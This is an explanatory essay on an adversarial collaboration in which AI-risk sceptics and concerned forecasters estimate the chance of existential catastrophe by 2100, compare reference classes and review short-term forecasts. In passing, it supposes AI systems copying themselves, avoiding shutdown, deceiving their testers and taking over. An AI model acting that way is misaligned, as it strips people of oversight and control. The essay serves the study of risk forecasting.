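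The extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it greatly surpasses people would also make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. That view less easily explains why the most worried participants overestimated how worried other people were. Those overestimates suggest that they spent much of their time with people who agreed with them.

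### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had seen little of the arguments for AI risk before the tournament. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists it expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended some of the concerned group. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and debating, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

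Everyone in the study estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this more strictly than most writers do. Humans had to go extinct, or for at least a million years world output had to stay below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. A takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless would not normally count.

| Forecast | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
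|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The institute picked people because they disagreed, so nobody can tell from these medians how common either view is.

Forecasts changed little between start and end, and the debate explained little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously or seemed likely to regulate it. One went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, which reflects more hope about survival but not obviously about who would be in charge.

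Historical evidence changed two participants' forecasts. A concerned participant had considered what happened to other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared, found that record "substantially less bleak" than expected, and went from 22.9% to 17.5%. The odds fell from about 0.30 to 0.21, which is equivalent to updating on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.7. A sceptic went from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of fear of a "Thucydides Trap", the idea that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens an established one. This sceptic was worried about a period in which AI systems were gaining control over people but were not yet clearly superior. Both changes are sensible responses to historical evidence, but they are much smaller than the gap between the concerned and sceptical groups.

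Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap either. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other group would have. Scholars in other fields also find it hard to change one another's minds. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in adversarial collaborations reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

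Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning events whose outcome by 2030 would change their estimates. The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar organisation would conclude that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely and the median sceptic 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that narrowing would come from concerned participants lowering their estimates if testers did not reach this conclusion. If they did, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%.

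### Gradual change or a more intelligent species

The Forecasting Research Institute traced much of the remaining disagreement to beliefs that go beyond AI. It describes the sceptics as "somewhat anchored" on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction seem unlikely. The concerned forecasters started from the extinctions that have often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as the loss of large mammals on most continents. If that is the right precedent, people are in grave danger as soon as AI is much more capable than they are.

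Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans would keep surviving alongside something cleverer.

Participants on both sides, whom the study identifies by aliases, drew on history. Teshi, who was concerned, expected AI to shape the planet's future, much as humans now shape most of its surface more than other mammals do. Blake, a sceptic, answered the comparison with pests by asking what society had ever tried to exterminate every cockroach. Blake also thought that a clever enough system would use the universe's abundant energy and leave people alone. Xander, who was concerned, replied to similar suggestions that a system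 would have most use for the Earth's resources early in its expansion, when it had the least to work with. Xander's argument seems stronger, since humans have cleared forests without first checking whether they could farm elsewhere. But it assumes that the system would try to expand, and the fate of other species is not evidence for that.

Blake's own precedents were failed alarms, including the "population bomb", the scare over Halley's Comet and the Y2K computer bug. Blake thinks such theories sound reasonable but fail because the world is too complex for them. The comet was never dangerous, but programmers spent years repairing software before 2000, so the quiet outcome may show either that the Y2K warning was wrong or that people responded well to it. A sceptic can use either reading, but the second is reassuring only if people act on warnings.

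Several participants doubted that base rates could help. Wesley, who was concerned, called reference classes "less appropriate in this domain" and preferred to argue about how AI works. Wesley added that different classes suggest different starting points, which should make people wary of extreme confidence. Blake, who had to state the other side's best arguments, included the claim that sceptics are "too anchored on irrelevancies like base rates and slower timelines." Stella, also concerned, did the same exercise for the sceptics and applied a base rate to arguments themselves, saying that long chains of reasoning about vague concepts such as intelligence are often wrong.

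The concerned are somewhat inconsistent in rejecting base rates while starting from the extinction of the mammoths, which is itself a selective reference class. They can defend it as an example of a mechanism, but then they have to show that the mechanism also applies to AI. The sceptics' starting point, that "the world usually changes slowly", is no more neutral. It is true of most years, but forecasters want to know about the exceptions. Rosenberg and colleagues list the Industrial Revolution, extinctions after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, earlier technological scares, and economic growth from new technologies as examples of historical classes from the debate. They don't list conquests or governments, although these are closer to a struggle between organised, planning parties than any of the classes they do list.

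Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about who bore the burden of proof. One thought that the concerned rely on long theoretical arguments because they are predicting a break with precedent, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. Another agreed but said this didn't help the concerned, because long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, whatever the motive for making them. That is a fair reason to discount such arguments, but it doesn't establish by how much, and a reader who cuts their estimate from 20% to 2% because of it is still well above the median sceptic.

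### Which outcome happens by default

Teshi noticed that the two starting points lead to different arithmetic. Sceptics tended to multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive.

Suppose each list has five independent items, each with a 50% chance. The chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The sceptic takes this as the chance of extinction, while the concerned forecaster takes it as the chance of survival and so puts extinction at about 97%. The figures are invented, but they show how two careful people can use the same method and reach opposite results.

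One objection to both lists is that their items are not independent. If developers find a reliable way to control one powerful system, they will probably do better with the next, and if one safeguard fails because a system can deceive its testers, others may fail for the same reason. More importantly, each list rests on an assumption about what happens if nobody acts, which historical cases can help forecasters examine. People have usually adapted to new technologies, while large animals that met human hunters usually declined. Forecasters therefore choose a reference class before they multiply any probabilities, and adding more steps to either list cannot correct that choice.

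### The next thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harm. The harms, all caused by AI or its misuse, included extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in well-being to below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The median country scored about 5.7 at the time.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
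| Existential catastrophe by 2100, strict definition | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any of the wider set before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the wider set, 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of the wider set, 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The periods do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.

The concerned participants expected most of the danger to come before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over centuries. Participants were asked when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the 11 sceptics said never. Yet both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks. The sceptics expected a long delay between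 that point and AI gaining so much power over humans, because some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and societies might decide not to deploy the systems widely.

How much of the gap comes from timing depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. On the strict question, the concerned group's estimate is about 170 times the sceptics'. Widening the range of harm, with the same deadline, cuts the ratio to less than 5, and then extending the deadline cuts it to 1.3. In percentage points, the gap grows from 20 to 27 with the wider range of harm, then shrinks to 10 with the later deadline. The sceptics' estimate is so low largely because the outcome is defined strictly, and much of their remaining disagreement with the concerned group is about timing.

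The sceptics' belief in gradual change is a good reason to doubt that humanity will be extinct by 2100, but it gives little reason to expect humanity to stay in control, since Neanderthals disappeared over thousands of years. Many sceptics seem to have recognised this, and some were quite worried. One, with the alias Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### A calculation with different weights

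A forecaster who can't decide which history applies can use several reference classes at once, weighting each by the probability that it is the right guide:

P = w₁ × b₁ + w₂ × b₂ + w₃ × b₃ + w₄ × b₄

The weights w add up to 100%, and b is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which here includes a permanent loss of human control, if AI behaves like a typical member of that class. All the inputs in the table are illustrative; they are not estimates from the historical record, and no forecaster in the study supplied them.

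| Reference class | Base rate | Reader A's weight | Reader B's weight | Reader C's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies | 0.01% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| States and large companies | 1% | 9.5% | 30% | 20% |
| Conquests by a better-equipped side | 20% | 0.4% | 15% | 30% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 50% | 0.1% | 5% | 40% |
| **Combined probability** | | **0.23%** | **5.8%** | **26%** |

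The three readers agree about what happened in every class, but their estimates range from about one in 400 to one in four. More research on how many mammals went extinct would hardly narrow the gap between A and C. They would have to argue about whether AI shares the features that made humans so destructive, or the features that have let people manage new technologies.

Even a small weight on an alarming class can raise the answer substantially. In this table, each percentage point of weight on the arrival of a more capable species adds half a point. To stay at 0.12%, a reader would have to give that class a weight below 0.24%, even if every other class carried no risk. That requires a lot of confidence in the choice of an analogy. A sceptic could instead dispute the 50% base rate. If C replaced it with 1.4%, the share of mammal species lost since 1500, C's answer would drop from 26% to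 about 7%. The strict definition of catastrophe and the deadline of 2100 would also justify lower base rates.

The result also depends on how the figures are combined. Simple averaging is correct if the weights are the probabilities that each class applies. People who think of the classes as advisers, each partly right, sometimes take a weighted geometric mean of the odds, which lets a very low figure pull the result down further. Rosenberg and colleagues use an equal-weight version to merge two participants' forecasts of a crux. With B's weights, the geometric mean gives 0.2%, while simple averaging gives 5.8%. Simple averaging seems more appropriate here because B is unsure which history AI will follow, and a harmless-looking history does not reduce the danger from a 5% chance of the worst one.

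### How the short-term forecasts turned out

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, while experts predicted 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five before the experts'. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a September 2025 follow-up, which found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress. Superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to AI test results that then occurred.

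The sceptics expected faster progress than the concerned participants on at least one question. In 2023 the institute asked how likely it was that AI would be responsible, by 2030, for solving the Collatz conjecture or any problem still unsolved on David Hilbert's 1900 list or the list of Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic said 20% and the median concerned participant 10%.

Neither group thought the risk would change much if AI solved one of these mathematics problems. The median sceptic put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.12% if that happened and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's medians were 20% if it happened and about 24% if it did not. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics and, by their own account, have little reason to change their estimate of the risk.

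Faster progress weakens the sceptics' expectation that some three and a half centuries would pass between powerful AI and the displacement of humans. If they misjudged that delay as they misjudged the Olympiad, some of the harm they expected after 2100 would happen this century. Faster progress makes little difference to whether powerful AI arrives by 2100, because the median sceptic already thought this 90% likely. Raising that to 100% would lift an estimate of 0.12% only to about 0.13%, if all the risk came from such systems. Scores in mathematics do not test the sceptics' other reasons for doubt, which are that AI may not want to kill people and that killing everyone is hard.

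A good short-term record would also be limited evidence of skill at forecasting 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on forecasting skill covers political events up to two years ahead, and that nobody has shown that anyone can forecast technology well over such long periods. The participants' conditional estimates were also unstable. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes estimating the risk of existential catastrophe if two AI disasters of increasing size happened by 2030, their median was 37%, but it was 17% when they spent about an hour on nearly the same question.
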